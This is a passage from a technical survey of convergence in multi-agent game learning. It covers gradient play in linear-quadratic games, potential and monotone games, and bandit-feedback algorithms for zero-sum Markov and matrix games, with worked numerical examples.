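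Unequal step sizes cannot make the equal equilibrium attracting, because they multiply each row of the Jacobian by a positive number, which does not change the sign of the determinant. The determinant is negative, since 1.375² is less than 1.580², and a two-by-two matrix with a negative determinant always has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The unequal equilibria stay attracting for any ratio of small step sizes. This agrees with *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (Chasnov, Calderone and colleagues, 2020), which shows that when two players each choose a single number, an equilibrium that is stable at equal learning rates stays stable at unequal ones. Their companion paper on vector-valued choices shows that every equilibrium of a zero-sum game has this property.

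The determinant argument does not rule out stability in the two games where Mazumdar and colleagues found cycles. In one of them, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06. Two are negative, so the determinant is positive, and some ratio of step sizes might make the equilibrium stable. Finding that ratio requires the Jacobian, which depends on both players' costs. A player can change its own step size without this information, but can only tell whether the change helps by trying it.

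### Remedies that need more information

The natural gradient multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of Σ to correct for how much each state variable moves. Fazel and colleagues proved that it gives a lone controller a better convergence rate. A player can estimate Σ from its own runs if it sees the state, but not if it sees only costs. A faster variant, the Gauss–Newton method, also requires the player to know how strongly its actions move the state. In the running example, Σ is a single positive number shared by both players, so the natural gradient changes how fast they leave the equal equilibrium but not the direction.

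Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Search for Non-Cooperative Dynamic Games*, instead add a penalty to each player's cost, with weight ρ, for deviating from a reference policy, which can be any stabilising policy. They prove that a large enough ρ makes the equilibrium of the modified game attracting. A larger ρ also moves that equilibrium further from the original one and towards the reference. In one of their simulated games, a ρ of 0.001 was enough to stop the cycling.

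In the running example, a reference gain of 0.8 for both players makes the equal equilibrium attracting once ρ exceeds about 0.24. With ρ = 0.3, players who start nearby settle at gains of 0.705 each instead of 0.699. Neither player has to know the other's costs, but both must adopt the penalty, and their reference policies must together stabilise the system. In a competitive setting, a player who ignored the penalty and moved to a lower gain could shift control effort to the other.

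Chao and Etesami (2026), in *Global Convergence to Nash Equilibrium in Nonconvex General-Sum Games*, propose a rule that can converge to a strict saddle. At each update, one randomly chosen player moves, and the rule corrects its gradient step when that step would not reliably bring the players closer to equilibrium. In its simplest form, the corrected step descends the sum of the amounts by which each player could lower its cost by best-responding. That sum is zero only at an equilibrium, so it serves as the single decreasing quantity that gradient play lacks. The rule converged to an equilibrium in their simulated LQ games, but their proof assumes that the gradients change at a bounded rate everywhere, which fails in LQ games near the edge of the stable region.

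The correction also requires each player to know how its own gain affects its rivals' costs and what their best responses are. In the running example, player 1 would have to know player 2's weights. A designer who has everyone's cost functions can use the rule to compute an equilibrium, but a player who knows only its own cost function cannot run it alone. Players could report their costs to one another after each trial and estimate the missing slopes from those reports, but a player that benefits from the others' errors would have a reason to misreport.

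## Linear-quadratic games in which learning is proved to converge

Gradient play can fail in LQ games because no single quantity is guaranteed to fall with each update. For several narrower classes of games, researchers have found a quantity that does fall, such as a cost that all the players affect in the same way or the players' distance from equilibrium. For players who fit models, convergence proofs rely instead on the best responses being a contraction.

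Most of these classes restrict the other players' costs, so a player that doesn't know those costs usually cannot tell whether its game belongs to the class.

### Zero-sum games

In a zero-sum LQ game, player 1 minimises a cost that player 2 maximises. A zero-sum relative of the running example is

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) + v(t), with cost 0.25x² + u² − rv² summed over time.

Player 2 chooses v and wants the state to be large, but each unit of its squared effort lowers the total by r.

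*Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) imposes two conditions. The penalty weight r on player 2's effort must be large enough that player 2 cannot drive the cost to infinity, which here requires r > 4.25. The weight on the state must also stay positive after subtracting player 2's effort penalty. If player 2 plays v = Lx at equilibrium, then 0.25 − rL² must be positive, which requires r above about 11.3. Without this condition, player 1 might benefit from letting the state persist, because player 2's effort penalty is subtracted from player 1's cost. Together the conditions guarantee exactly one equilibrium. At r = 12, player 1 uses a gain of 1.674 and player 2 pushes the state outwards with v = 0.140x.

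The players update their policies in turn rather than simultaneously. Player 2 holds its policy fixed while player 1 solves the resulting regulator problem by gradient descent. Player 2 then takes one gradient step on the cost that remains after player 1 has fully adapted. This cost improves as learning proceeds, and under the paper's conditions its only stationary point is the equilibrium. After each of player 2's steps, a projection returns its gain to a safe set, inside ±0.144 in the example, so that player 1's next problem has a stabilising solution.

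Zhang and colleagues prove sublinear convergence from any permitted starting point and linear convergence near the equilibrium, where each update shrinks the error by a constant factor. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) removes the projection by proving that the updates themselves keep the system stable. In *Learning Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Improved Sample Complexity and Last-Iterate Convergence* (2025), Wu, Barakat and colleagues study players who estimate gradients from costs. Their method needs about 1/ε² simulated runs, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come within ε of equilibrium, and the guarantee applies to the final policies.

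A player can rely on these theorems only if it knows that its opponent's cost is exactly the negative of its own, so the opponent has no private objective. The players must also agree on which of them waits for the other. Both requirements are easy to meet in robust control, where the opponent is an imaginary disturbance and one designer simulates both sides.

### Games with a potential function

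A potential function Φ assigns a number to every combination of policies, and when one player alone changes its policy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. The gradient of each player's cost with respect to its own policy therefore equals the gradient of Φ with respect to that policy, so players who descend their own costs all descend Φ, even if they don't know it exists. Any combination of policies that minimises Φ is a Nash equilibrium.

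Hosseinirad, Salizzoni and colleagues (2023), in *On Linear Quadratic Potential Games*, test for a potential by comparing cross-derivatives. A potential exists only if, at every combination of gains, the effect of player 2's gain on player 1's slope equals the effect of player 1's gain on player 2's slope. In the running example, these effects are 11.64 and 1.70 at the equilibrium with gains 1.309 and 0.191, so the game has no potential.

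Rescaling the costs does not help, because no single factor makes the two numbers equal at both equilibria. Multiplying player 1's cost by 0.146 leaves its behaviour unchanged and makes them equal at this equilibrium, but the mirror-image equilibrium would require a factor of about 6.9.

Hosseinirad and colleagues prove that a two-player feedback game with a one-dimensional state and a finite horizon has a potential only if both players have the same costs at every step after the first, so each player's cost must include the other's effort. This is because a change in player 1's gain changes the state, which changes player 2's actions and therefore player 2's effort cost. Player 1 ignores this effect unless its own cost includes player 2's effort.

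Earlier papers had claimed that equal weights on the state were enough. Hosseinirad and colleagues say this is true of open-loop plans, where player 2's actions stay the same whatever happens to the state, but false of feedback policies. They expect the conditions to be about as restrictive in games with more state variables but have not proved it.

If both players in the running example minimised 0.25x² + u₁² + u₂², gradient play with small steps would solve a single regulator problem and converge to a gain of 0.784 for each player from any stabilising initial gains. However, the players would then have no private objectives.

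Players can have private costs when each has its own state, which only its own actions affect, and reacts only to that state. One player's feedback gain then has no effect on another's actions. Hosseinirad and colleagues prove that such a game has a potential if, for every pair of players, the two costs agree on the weight of the product of the players' states and on the weight of the product of their actions. Each player's cost can put any weights on its own state and actions.

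One example is a group of vehicles keeping formation, where each vehicle must put as much weight on its distance from a neighbour as the neighbour puts on its distance from that vehicle. A vehicle cannot observe whether this holds. The other example is a market in which firms sell from their own stocks at a price that falls with total sales. The symmetry is automatic here because every firm faces the same price, so a firm can know that its market meets the condition without knowing its rivals' targets.

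Each player may respond only to its own state, so minimising the potential Φ is not an ordinary regulator problem. Hosseinirad and colleagues prove that a minimum exists, but gradient descent on Φ is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, which need not be an equilibrium.

### Approximate potentials

An α-potential function Φ relaxes the definition of a potential function. When one player changes its policy, the change in Φ may differ from the change in that player's cost by up to α. Minimising Φ then gives an α-equilibrium, in which no player can reduce its cost by more than α by changing only its own policy. If costs are bounded, even Φ = 0 satisfies the definition for a large enough α, so the guarantee is useful only if α is small compared with the costs.

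*Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games*, by Plank and Zhang, uses this idea in continuous-time games with a finite horizon. Each player again has its own state and reacts only to it. The asymmetry between players is

C = maxᵢ Σⱼ |Qⁱᵢⱼ − Qʲⱼᵢ|,

where Qⁱᵢⱼ is the weight that player i's cost gives to the product of its own state and player j's. If two vehicles penalise the squared distance between them with weights 1 and 0.6, then C = 0.4.

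If C = 0, Φ is an exact potential. If Φ is also convex, simultaneous gradient descent by all players converges to an equilibrium at a linear rate, so the number of updates needed for accuracy ε grows as log(1/ε). The total computation grows in proportion to the number of players.

The proof splits each policy into an intercept, which moves the average path of a player's state, and a slope, which corrects random deviations from that path. The costs split in the same way. The slopes affect only the size of the deviations, so each player's slope solves a separate control problem. The players interact only through the intercepts, and Φ is strongly convex in them, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

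If the asymmetry C is positive, the players converge to policies where no player can cut its own cost by more than ε + δ by changing policy alone, with δ of order NC² for N players. Plank and Zhang simulated ten players on random networks in which one player might care about another but not vice versa. After 40 updates, the policies were about as close to the exact equilibrium as on symmetric networks, so the bound appears to be conservative. They computed the gradients by differentiating a simulated model, with 20,000 sample paths per update. Players who measured only their own costs would have much noisier gradients.

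The running example is far from having a potential. Suppose player 1's gain is 1.3 or 1.0 and player 2's is 0.2 or 0.5, and the players go round the four combinations, changing one gain at a time:

| Change | Effect on the cost of the player who changes |
|---|---|
| Player 1 lowers its gain from 1.3 to 1.0 while player 2 uses 0.2 | +0.886 |
| Player 2 raises its gain from 0.2 to 0.5 while player 1 uses 1.0 | −0.139 |
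| Player 1 raises its gain from 1.0 to 1.3 while player 2 uses 0.5 | +0.354 |
| Player 2 lowers its gain from 0.5 to 0.2 while player 1 uses 1.3 | −0.134 |

The gains return to their starting values, so the four effects would sum to zero if the game had an exact potential, but they sum to 0.967. An α-potential can differ from each effect by at most α, so α must be at least 0.967/4, or about 0.24. Player 2's total cost at the nearby equilibrium is only 0.38, so a guarantee that it cannot save more than 0.24 is very weak.

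Varga bounds α by how much the players' weights on the state differ, which would make it zero in the running example. The bound assumes that the others' actions stay fixed when one player deviates, which is correct for open-loop plans but not for feedback. If both gains are 1 and player 1 switches to its best response of 0.39, its cost falls by 0.61. The discrete-time version of Varga's reference function, which adds both players' efforts to the state cost, falls by only 0.02, because the state takes longer to decay and player 2 has to use more effort. *An α-Potential Game Approach to N-Player Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games* (2026) also constructs an α-potential for open-loop plans.

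Players who can communicate could work out α together. In *Distributed Learning of α-Potential Functions in Strategic Multi-agent Systems* (2026), players arranged in a ring exchange information with their neighbours and jointly fit a potential. In a small LQ network game without a state, the fitted function was a closer approximation than one derived from a formula. Rivals with private costs would have little reason to cooperate like this.

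### Finite horizons and weak coupling

Hambly and colleagues' theorem on natural gradient play in games of T steps does not require a potential or opposed interests. With a one-dimensional state, player i's update of its gain for each step is

kᵢ(new) = kᵢ − 2η(kᵢ − pᵢc),

where pᵢ is its cost coefficient from the next step onwards. With exact gradients, each player needs the dynamics and the others' current gains but not their costs.

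Hambly and colleagues prove that the sum of the players' excess costs shrinks by a constant factor per update. A player's excess cost is the cost of its current policy when the others play their equilibrium policies, minus its equilibrium cost. Each player's own step reduces its excess cost by a certain fraction, but the other players' distance from equilibrium pushes its gradient in the wrong direction. The theorem's condition ensures that the reduction is larger than the harm from this gradient error.

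Hambly and colleagues interpret this condition as a minimum level of noise in the system. But noise also raises the costs and the state's variance, which appear in the condition too. If these are replaced by the smallest values they can have, the noise cancels. For two players, what remains is the requirement

b²q/w < 1/(T√(20(T + 1)⁵)),

where b is the largest effect of an action on the state, q the smallest weight on the state and w the smallest weight on effort. The right side is 0.040 for a one-step game and 0.0005 for five steps. In the running example the left side is 0.25, so the condition fails at every level of noise. Any game that satisfies it has players who affect the state weakly or care little about it compared with their effort.

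Noise does not appear in the exact update either, so it cannot change the gains' path. Suppose the final costs in the earlier game, where each player can push one of two state variables and one move remains, are instead (x₁ + 3x₂)² + x₂² for player 1 and (x₂ + 3x₁)² + x₁² for player 2. This game has exactly one equilibrium. If the players' gains differ from their equilibrium values by equal and opposite amounts, each update multiplies the error by 1 + 2η, so the gains move away from equilibrium however much noise there is. Weak coupling rules out such games.

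The condition is also far from necessary. In a finite-horizon version of the running example with a final cost of 0.25x², once the later gains have converged, each update multiplies the two components of the error at a given time step by 1 − 2η and 1 − 2η(1 + p₁ + p₂). The cost coefficients p₁ and p₂ never exceed 1.159, so the gains converge from any starting point for every step size η below 0.30.

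A player could not check the theorem's condition, because it depends on every player's costs and on the equilibrium gains. *Scalable Natural Policy Gradient for General-Sum Linear Quadratic Games with Known Parameters* (Shibl, Suttle and Gupta, 2025) studies the same finite-horizon games and also assumes that the parameters are known.

### Two players and a one-dimensional state

In a two-player game with a one-dimensional state, each player has one gain, so every learning path lies in a plane. Salizzoni and Kamgarpour (2025) study this class in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent in Scalar Two-Agent Infinite-Horizon...*. A short calculation shows that the gains converge when the steps are infinitely small.

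Gradient play moves gain kᵢ at the rate −∂Jᵢ/∂kᵢ. Multiplying both players' rates by (1 − c²)²/2 changes the speed of the motion but not its path. After this change, and with the effort weights set to 1, the derivative of player i's rate with respect to its own gain is

−(1 − c² + σᵢ + kᵢ²),

where σᵢ is its weight on the state. This is negative for every stabilising pair of gains, so the motion shrinks every area in the plane. A cycle is impossible, because the motion would carry the area inside it onto itself. The gains also cannot cross the edge of the stable region, where rising costs push them back, and they cannot grow without limit. The only remaining possibility is that they converge to an equilibrium. The same argument works for unequal effort weights.

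The argument does not extend to larger games. With four gains, a shrinking volume can still contain a cycle, and Mazumdar and colleagues found their cycles in games of this size.

Convergence is fast near an attracting equilibrium. At the equilibrium with gains of 1.309 and 0.191, the smaller eigenvalue of the Jacobian is 1.3, so with a step size of 0.05 the remaining error shrinks by about 7 per cent per update. The step size has to be small enough to keep the system stable.

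Convergence to some equilibrium does not tell the players which one they will reach. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *On Two-Player Scalar Discrete-Time Linear Quadratic Games*, find that when there are several equilibria, the socially better ones are systematically saddle points of best-response iteration, as the equal equilibrium is in the running example. They also prove that several equilibria are possible with unequal weights only if

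|a| ≥ √σ + √(σ − σ′),

where σ is the larger of the two weights on the state, relative to effort, and σ′ is the smaller.

This result gives a player a test for uniqueness that does not require knowing the opponent's weight. The right side is never smaller than the square root of the player's own weight, so the equilibrium is unique if |a| is below that square root. For example, a player with a weight of 4 can be sure the equilibrium is unique when a = 1.5, since 1.5 is less than 2. With small enough steps, the players will then reach it from any stabilising start. The player must still know a, the effect of each player's actions on the state, and that there is only one opponent. The test fails in the running example because 2 is greater than 0.5.

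### Monotone games without a state

Learning from bandit feedback is best understood in monotone games, where there is no state and each player chooses a number or vector from a convex set. Let gᵢ(x) be the slope of player i's cost in its own action when the players' actions are x. The game is monotone if, for any two combinations of actions x and y,

Σᵢ (gᵢ(x) − gᵢ(y))(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≥ 0.

It is strongly monotone if the sum is at least μ times the squared distance between x and y, for some μ > 0.

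A one-period market with two firms is an example. The price is 100 − u₁ − u₂, and firm i has a private marginal cost mᵢ, so the slope of its cost (its negative profit) is 2uᵢ + uⱼ − 100 + mᵢ. If two combinations of outputs differ by d₁ and d₂, the sum in the definition is

d₁(2d₁ + d₂) + d₂(2d₂ + d₁) = d₁² + d₂² + (d₁ + d₂)².

This is at least d₁² + d₂², so the market is strongly monotone with μ = 1. The expression does not contain the marginal costs, so a firm that knows demand is linear and its rival's marginal cost is constant can verify the condition without knowing that cost.

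All slopes are zero at an equilibrium inside the action sets. In a strongly monotone game, the definition therefore implies that under gradient play with very small steps, the players' squared distance D from equilibrium shrinks at a rate of at least 2μD. It follows that the equilibrium is unique and that the players approach it from any starting point.

In 2018 Mario Bravo, David Leslie and Panayotis Mertikopoulos proved that this still works when each player sees only the cost of the action it took. Each player uses the one-point estimate of its slope and shrinks the perturbation size r over time. With a step size of about 1/t at play t, each update adds to D a bias term of order r/t and a noise term of order 1/(t²r²). The two terms are equal when r = t^(−1/3), which gives an expected squared distance of order T^(−1/3) after T plays.

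This was slower than the known limit, since even a lone decision-maker who sees only costs cannot in general do better than T^(−1/2). Wenjia Ba and co-authors (2025) reached that rate in strongly monotone games, apart from logarithmic factors. Their method uses a barrier function to fit the shape of each player's trial perturbations to its action set. Reducing the distance from equilibrium by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as many plays at the faster rate and a million times as many at the slower one.

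Without strong monotonicity, the players can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. If player 1's cost is x₁x₂ and player 2's is −x₁x₂, the sum in the definition is always zero, and gradient play with very small steps keeps the players at a constant distance from the equilibrium at (0, 0). *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that solves zero-sum games of this kind on bounded convex sets. Each player uses it without seeing the opponent's actions or knowing how many dimensions they have.

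The method uses the fact that the average of the players' strategies converges even when the strategies cycle. It divides play into phases, and in each phase a player stays close to the average of its past strategies, mixing in a little exploration to estimate its payoffs. Phase t lasts about t³ rounds, so after T rounds about T^(1/4) phases have passed. The error of the average falls as one over the number of phases, which gives a rate of T^(−1/4) for the strategies the players actually use. This guarantee holds with high probability, whereas the best earlier rate, T^(−1/6), held only in expectation.

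### Why linear-quadratic games are usually not monotone

In an LQ game, the actions in the definition above become feedback gains. A strongly monotone game has only one equilibrium, so the running example, which has three, is not strongly monotone. Near the equal equilibrium, at gains of 0.8 and 0.6, the cost of the player with the higher gain has a slope of −0.107 in its own gain, so that player would raise its gain further. The other player's cost has a slope of 0.088, so that player would lower its gain. Comparing these gains with the reverse, 0.6 and 0.8, gives −0.078 for the sum in the definition, which strong monotonicity requires to be positive.

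Monotonicity can also be tested locally. The game is monotone on a convex set of gains only if, at every point of the set, the average of the Jacobian and its transpose has no negative eigenvalue. At the equal equilibrium the Jacobian is symmetric and has an eigenvalue of −1.01, so the condition fails. At the unequal equilibria the Jacobian's eigenvalues are positive, so gradient play converges there, but the average has an eigenvalue of −0.64. The game is therefore not monotone around these equilibria, and the bandit rates above do not apply to gradient play there.

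A unique equilibrium is not enough. With 1.5 in place of 2 in the dynamics, the running example has only the equal equilibrium. At equal gains the eigenvalue for changes in opposite directions is

2(1 − ac)/(1 − c²)²,

which is negative whenever c lies between 1/a and 1. For a = 1.5, this happens at equal gains between 0.25 and 0.417. The same formula applies to any two players with equal weights, so if a > 1, monotonicity fails near the edge of the stable region. With several state variables there is a further obstacle, because monotonicity requires each player's cost to be convex in its own policy, and the cost of a linear policy generally isn't.

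### Regularised games

Players can make such a game monotone by changing their costs. Suppose both players in the running example restrict their gains to between 0.6 and 1, which always stabilises the system, and each adds 5(kᵢ − 0.8)² to its own cost. Without this penalty, the lowest eigenvalue of the averaged Jacobian in this region is −9.26, at gains of 0.6 each. The penalty adds 10 to every eigenvalue, which makes the game strongly monotone. If each complete run from x = 1 counts as one play, the players could then learn from costs alone at the rate Ba and co-authors give.

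Each player's gain would converge to 0.747 instead of 0.699. At these gains, each player could lower its original cost from 1.086 to 1.057 by deviating, so the Nash gap is 0.029. With a penalty a tenth as large, the gains would be 0.705 and the gap would be below 0.001. The smaller penalty still makes the equilibrium attracting, but the game is no longer monotone and the guarantee covers only players who start near the equilibrium.

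The altered games of Velasevic and colleagues and of Li and colleagues, described earlier, also trade accuracy for convergence. In each case all the players must adopt the change, and a player cannot work out from its own cost alone how strong the change has to be. For example, raising player 2's weight on the state from 0.25 to 4 would change both the lowest eigenvalue and the required penalty.

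## Learning from own payoffs in Markov games with finitely many states

When a Markov game has finitely many states and actions, a player can store a separate probability distribution over actions for each state. Discounting keeps all costs finite whatever the players do, so the instability that limits learning in LQ games cannot occur. Learning is still difficult because each player's best policy depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too.

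### Why a state makes learning harder

The upkeep game, a small game related to the running example, has two states, low and high. At each step, each player either works, at a cost of 0.4, or rests at no cost. Both players incur an additional cost of 1 whenever the state is high. The next state is low if either player works and high if neither does, and the discount factor is 0.5. In one equilibrium, player 1 always works and player 2 always rests, and in another they swap roles. The working player has no incentive to rest because working costs 0.4 now and avoids a cost of 1 at the next step, which is worth 0.5 now.

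In a game defined by a payoff table, a player sees the full consequence of an action at once. In the upkeep game, resting has no immediate cost but may lead to costs later, so a player has to estimate the value of each state, meaning the total discounted cost from that state onward. That value depends on what the opponent does in every state the game may reach.

Suppose player 2 always works and player 1 always rests. Player 1 correctly learns that the low state has value 0 and the high state has value 1. If player 2 then stops working and player 1 keeps resting, the true values become 1 and 2. The next time player 1 rests in the low state, the state becomes high, and player 1 estimates the cost of resting as 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, when the true cost is 1. This estimate becomes correct only after player 1 has revised its value for the high state, and by then player 2 may have changed its strategy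 again.

No learner can solve this problem efficiently against an opponent that changes its policy at will. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* (Ablin and Cohen, 2025) cites a lower bound for zero-sum games with unknown dynamics, each lasting H steps and played T times. In the worst case, a learner's total loss relative to the best fixed policy is at least of order √(2ᴴT) or T, whichever is smaller. With 20 steps, the loss can therefore grow in proportion to the number of games for about a million games. In a game given by a single payoff table, it grows only like √T. Convergence theorems for Markov games therefore usually assume that all the players use the same learning rule.

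### Nash Q-learning and independent learners

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman's Nash Q-learning (2003) deals with the shifting environment by having each player model everyone. For every player j, each player keeps a table Qⱼ(s, a₁, a₂), which estimates j's total cost if the players take actions a₁ and a₂ in state s and play an equilibrium afterwards. After each step, it updates the entry for what just happened:

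Qⱼ(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α)Qⱼ(s, a₁, a₂) + α[cⱼ + γNⱼ(s′)],

where cⱼ is the cost that player j just paid, s′ is the next state, and Nⱼ(s′) is j's cost at a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoff tables are the current Q-values at s′. Player 1 cannot update player 2's table without seeing c₂. The method therefore does not work for players whose costs are private.

Even players who see everything must agree on which equilibrium Nⱼ refers to. In the upkeep game, if each player assumes the equilibrium in which the other works, both rest. Hu and Wellman's convergence proof avoids this problem by requiring every table that arises during learning to have an equilibrium of a special kind, such as an outcome that is best for every player.

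An independent learner keeps estimates only for its own actions and treats the other players as part of the environment. It needs no information about their costs or actions, but its environment changes as they learn. One remedy is to hold policies fixed for long periods, as Chu and colleagues do. Another, used by most of the algorithms below, is to update some estimates much more slowly than others.

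### In a zero-sum game the rival's objective is known

The strongest results concern two-player zero-sum games. Zhang (2026) points out in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* that neither player in these games has a private objective, because each can work out the other's payoff from its own. The players still have to learn the payoffs and the dynamics without seeing each other's actions.

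Zero-sum games also have no equilibrium selection problem, since in each state all equilibria give a player the same value. Positive results for zero-sum games therefore do not carry over to games where players have private costs, but lower bounds apply to any class that includes zero-sum games, because it contains the same hard examples.

A learner that knows the structure of a game can even do without seeing payoffs. Ablin and Cohen study zero-sum Markov games that are symmetric in each state, meaning that swapping the players' actions swaps their payoffs. Their learner doesn't see payoffs or know how the state changes, but it sees its opponent's actions. By imitating those actions state by state, it keeps its average payoff close to zero, the value of the game, even against a fully informed opponent.

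### An uncoupled algorithm, step by step

Standard learning rules for zero-sum games bring the players' average strategies to equilibrium while the strategies themselves keep cycling. Cai, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, gave the first rule with a proven rate for the strategies themselves when players see only their own payoffs. In a payoff table with A actions per player, player 1 does the following in round t:

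1. It draws an action from its current probabilities x and observes a loss σ between 0 and 1.
2. For every action a it computes a score g(a). This is ε ln x(a), plus σ/(x(a) + β) if a is the action it played.
3. It multiplies each probability x(a) by exp(−ηg(a)) and rescales, keeping every probability at least 1/(At²).

Player 2 does the same with its own losses. The settings are η = t^(−5/8), β = t^(−3/8) and ε = t^(−1/8).

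Dividing by the probability corrects for how rarely a player sees the losses of actions it rarely takes. Adding β to the denominator keeps the result from becoming very large but introduces a small bias. The logarithmic term is entropy regularisation. It is very negative for rare actions, so it lowers their estimated losses and pulls the strategy towards an even mixture. This makes the cycles spiral inwards.

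In round 256 the settings are η = 1/32, β = 1/8 and ε = 1/2. Suppose player 1 uses probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, draws the second action and sees a loss of 0.65. The loss estimate for that action is 0.65/(0.2 + 1/8) = 2. With the entropy terms, the scores are −0.11 and 1.20, and the new probabilities are 0.806 and 0.194. If the loss had been zero, the entropy terms would have raised the second probability to about 0.203.

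The rate follows from a balance of errors. Let D be the distance of the strategies from the equilibrium of the regularised game, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each round shrinks D by the fraction ηε = t^(−3/4) and adds new errors, and D settles roughly where the two effects cancel:

- The bias from β keeps D at about β/ε = t^(−1/4).
- The noise in the loss estimates keeps it at about η/β = t^(−1/4).
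- The regularised equilibrium itself moves by about 1/t per round as ε shrinks, which also gives t^(−1/4).

The players' combined Nash gap is at most of order √D + ε, which is of order t^(−1/8), so halving this bound takes 256 times as many rounds.

### Adding states to the algorithm

For Markov games, Cai and colleagues run this rule separately in each state, and the loss in step 2 becomes σ + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the player's value estimate for the next state. After the τth visit to state s, the player also updates the value there:

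V(s) ← (1 − α)V(s) + α(σ + γV(s′)), with α close to 1/τ.

The value estimates define a payoff table in each state, and the players adjust their policies to learn the equilibrium of that table. The estimates therefore have to change more slowly than the policies. At the 512th visit to a state, the policy's step size is about 1/32, while the weight on new information about the value is about 1/512 (ignoring factors that depend on γ).

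The changing tables add to the drift of the regularised equilibrium. With the best choice of exponents, D shrinks only like t^(−2/9), so the gap shrinks like t^(−1/9). Strictly, the theorem gives t^(−1/(9+ν)) for any ν > 0, and the constants are much larger when ν is small. With ν = 0.1, the bound contains L¹², where L is the longest expected time to get from one state to another.

Earlier entropy-regularised methods for Markov games required each player to tell its opponent the entropy of its policy, so that both could include the regularisation in their values. Cai and colleagues leave the entropy out of the values, so the players do not need to communicate, but the policies and values then correspond to slightly different games. Much of the proof deals with this mismatch.

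The theorem assumes that L is finite under every pair of policies. The upkeep game, which is not zero-sum, violates this assumption. If one player always works, the high state never returns, and neither player can update its estimates for that state. The assumption would hold, with L at most 10, if a random event flipped the state with probability 0.1 at each step.

Without this assumption, Cai and colleagues prove only that the players are close to equilibrium in most of the states they visit. Ignoring logarithms, the number of rounds in which they are more than u from equilibrium is at most of order S²A³/(u⁹(1 − γ)¹⁶) for S states. With γ = 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ)¹⁶ alone is 10¹⁶.

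### The limit of t^(−1/4)

Averages of strategies converge at the rate t^(−1/2) from the same feedback. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, proved that the strategies themselves cannot, because good play by one player hides information from the other. Player 1's expected losses in their example are

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays top | 2/3 − e | 1/3 + e |
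| Player 1 plays bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 |

where e is a small number that player 1 does not know. Player 2's equilibrium strategy is an even mixture for every e. Player 1's equilibrium strategy is to play top with probability 1/(2 − 6e), which is 0.59 if e = 0.05 and 0.43 if e = −0.05. Player 1 therefore has to learn e. But when player 2 mixes evenly, top and bottom both have an expected loss of exactly ½, whatever e is.

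If player 2 plays left with probability ½ + δ, the expected loss of top is ½ + δ/3 − 2δe. Player 1 can detect e only through δe, and each round gives information in proportion to (δe)². When player 2 always plays left (δ = 0.5), the average losses for e = 0.05 and e = −0.05 differ by 0.1. When δ = 0.05, they differ by 0.01, so player 1 needs about 100 times as many rounds to tell the two games apart.

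Suppose the players must have a gap of at most f in every round up to T. Then δ can be at most of order f, and player 1 has to detect values of e of order f. The total information is of order T × f² × f², and it must be at least of order 1, so f cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/4). If only the expected gap matters, player 2 can make large deviations in a fraction f of the rounds. The information is then of order T × f × f², so f cannot shrink faster than T^(−1/3).

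Of the first two algorithms to reach these rates, one required the players to share a random number so that they would explore in the same rounds, and the other had to be tuned for a fixed number of rounds. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*, removed both requirements and proved a rate of t^(−1/4) with high probability, up to logarithmic factors.

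Their method replaces the entropy with a log-barrier, minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose a player draws an action that has probability 0.01 and observes a loss of 1. Without the correction β, the loss estimate is 100. With η = 0.05, the entropy-based update multiplies the probability by e⁻⁵, which leaves 0.00007. The log-barrier update only divides it by 1 + η, which leaves about 0.0095, so a single unlucky draw has little effect. The proof also avoids the square root that slowed the rate of Cai and colleagues from t^(−1/4) to t^(−1/8), because it tracks the slopes of the regularised game instead of the distance to its equilibrium.

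Maiti and colleagues reach the same exponent, but their players see the payoff of the mixed strategy itself, whereas Fiegel and colleagues' players see the payoff of one randomly drawn action.

### What seeing the opponent's actions adds

In the example above, suppose player 1 also sees whether player 2 played left or right. It can then average its losses separately for each pair of actions. The loss of top against left is 0.617 if e = 0.05 and 0.717 if e = −0.05. This difference of 0.1 is the same however player 2 mixes, so player 1 can tell the two values of e apart even when player 2 plays well.

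*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the strategies can then converge at the rate t^(−1/2) with high probability. The players estimate the payoff table, solve a regularised version of it, and hold the solution fixed for a period that doubles in length each time. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) reduces the dependence on the number of actions d to the lowest possible. Zhang's comparison also includes a 2025 method by Yang Cai and co-authors that turns averages of strategies into strategies the players actually use. The last column evaluates each bound at d = 10 and a gap of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

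| Result | Opponent's actions seen | Gap after t rounds | Rounds for d = 10, gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, 2023 | No | d^(1/2) t^(−1/8) | 10¹² |
| Yang Cai and co-authors, 2025 | No | d^(1/5) t^(−1/5) | 10⁶ |
| Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | No | d² t^(−1/4) | 10¹² |
| Hait and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | d² t^(−1/2) | 10⁶ |
| Zhang, 2026 | Yes | d^(1/2) t^(−1/2) | 10³ |

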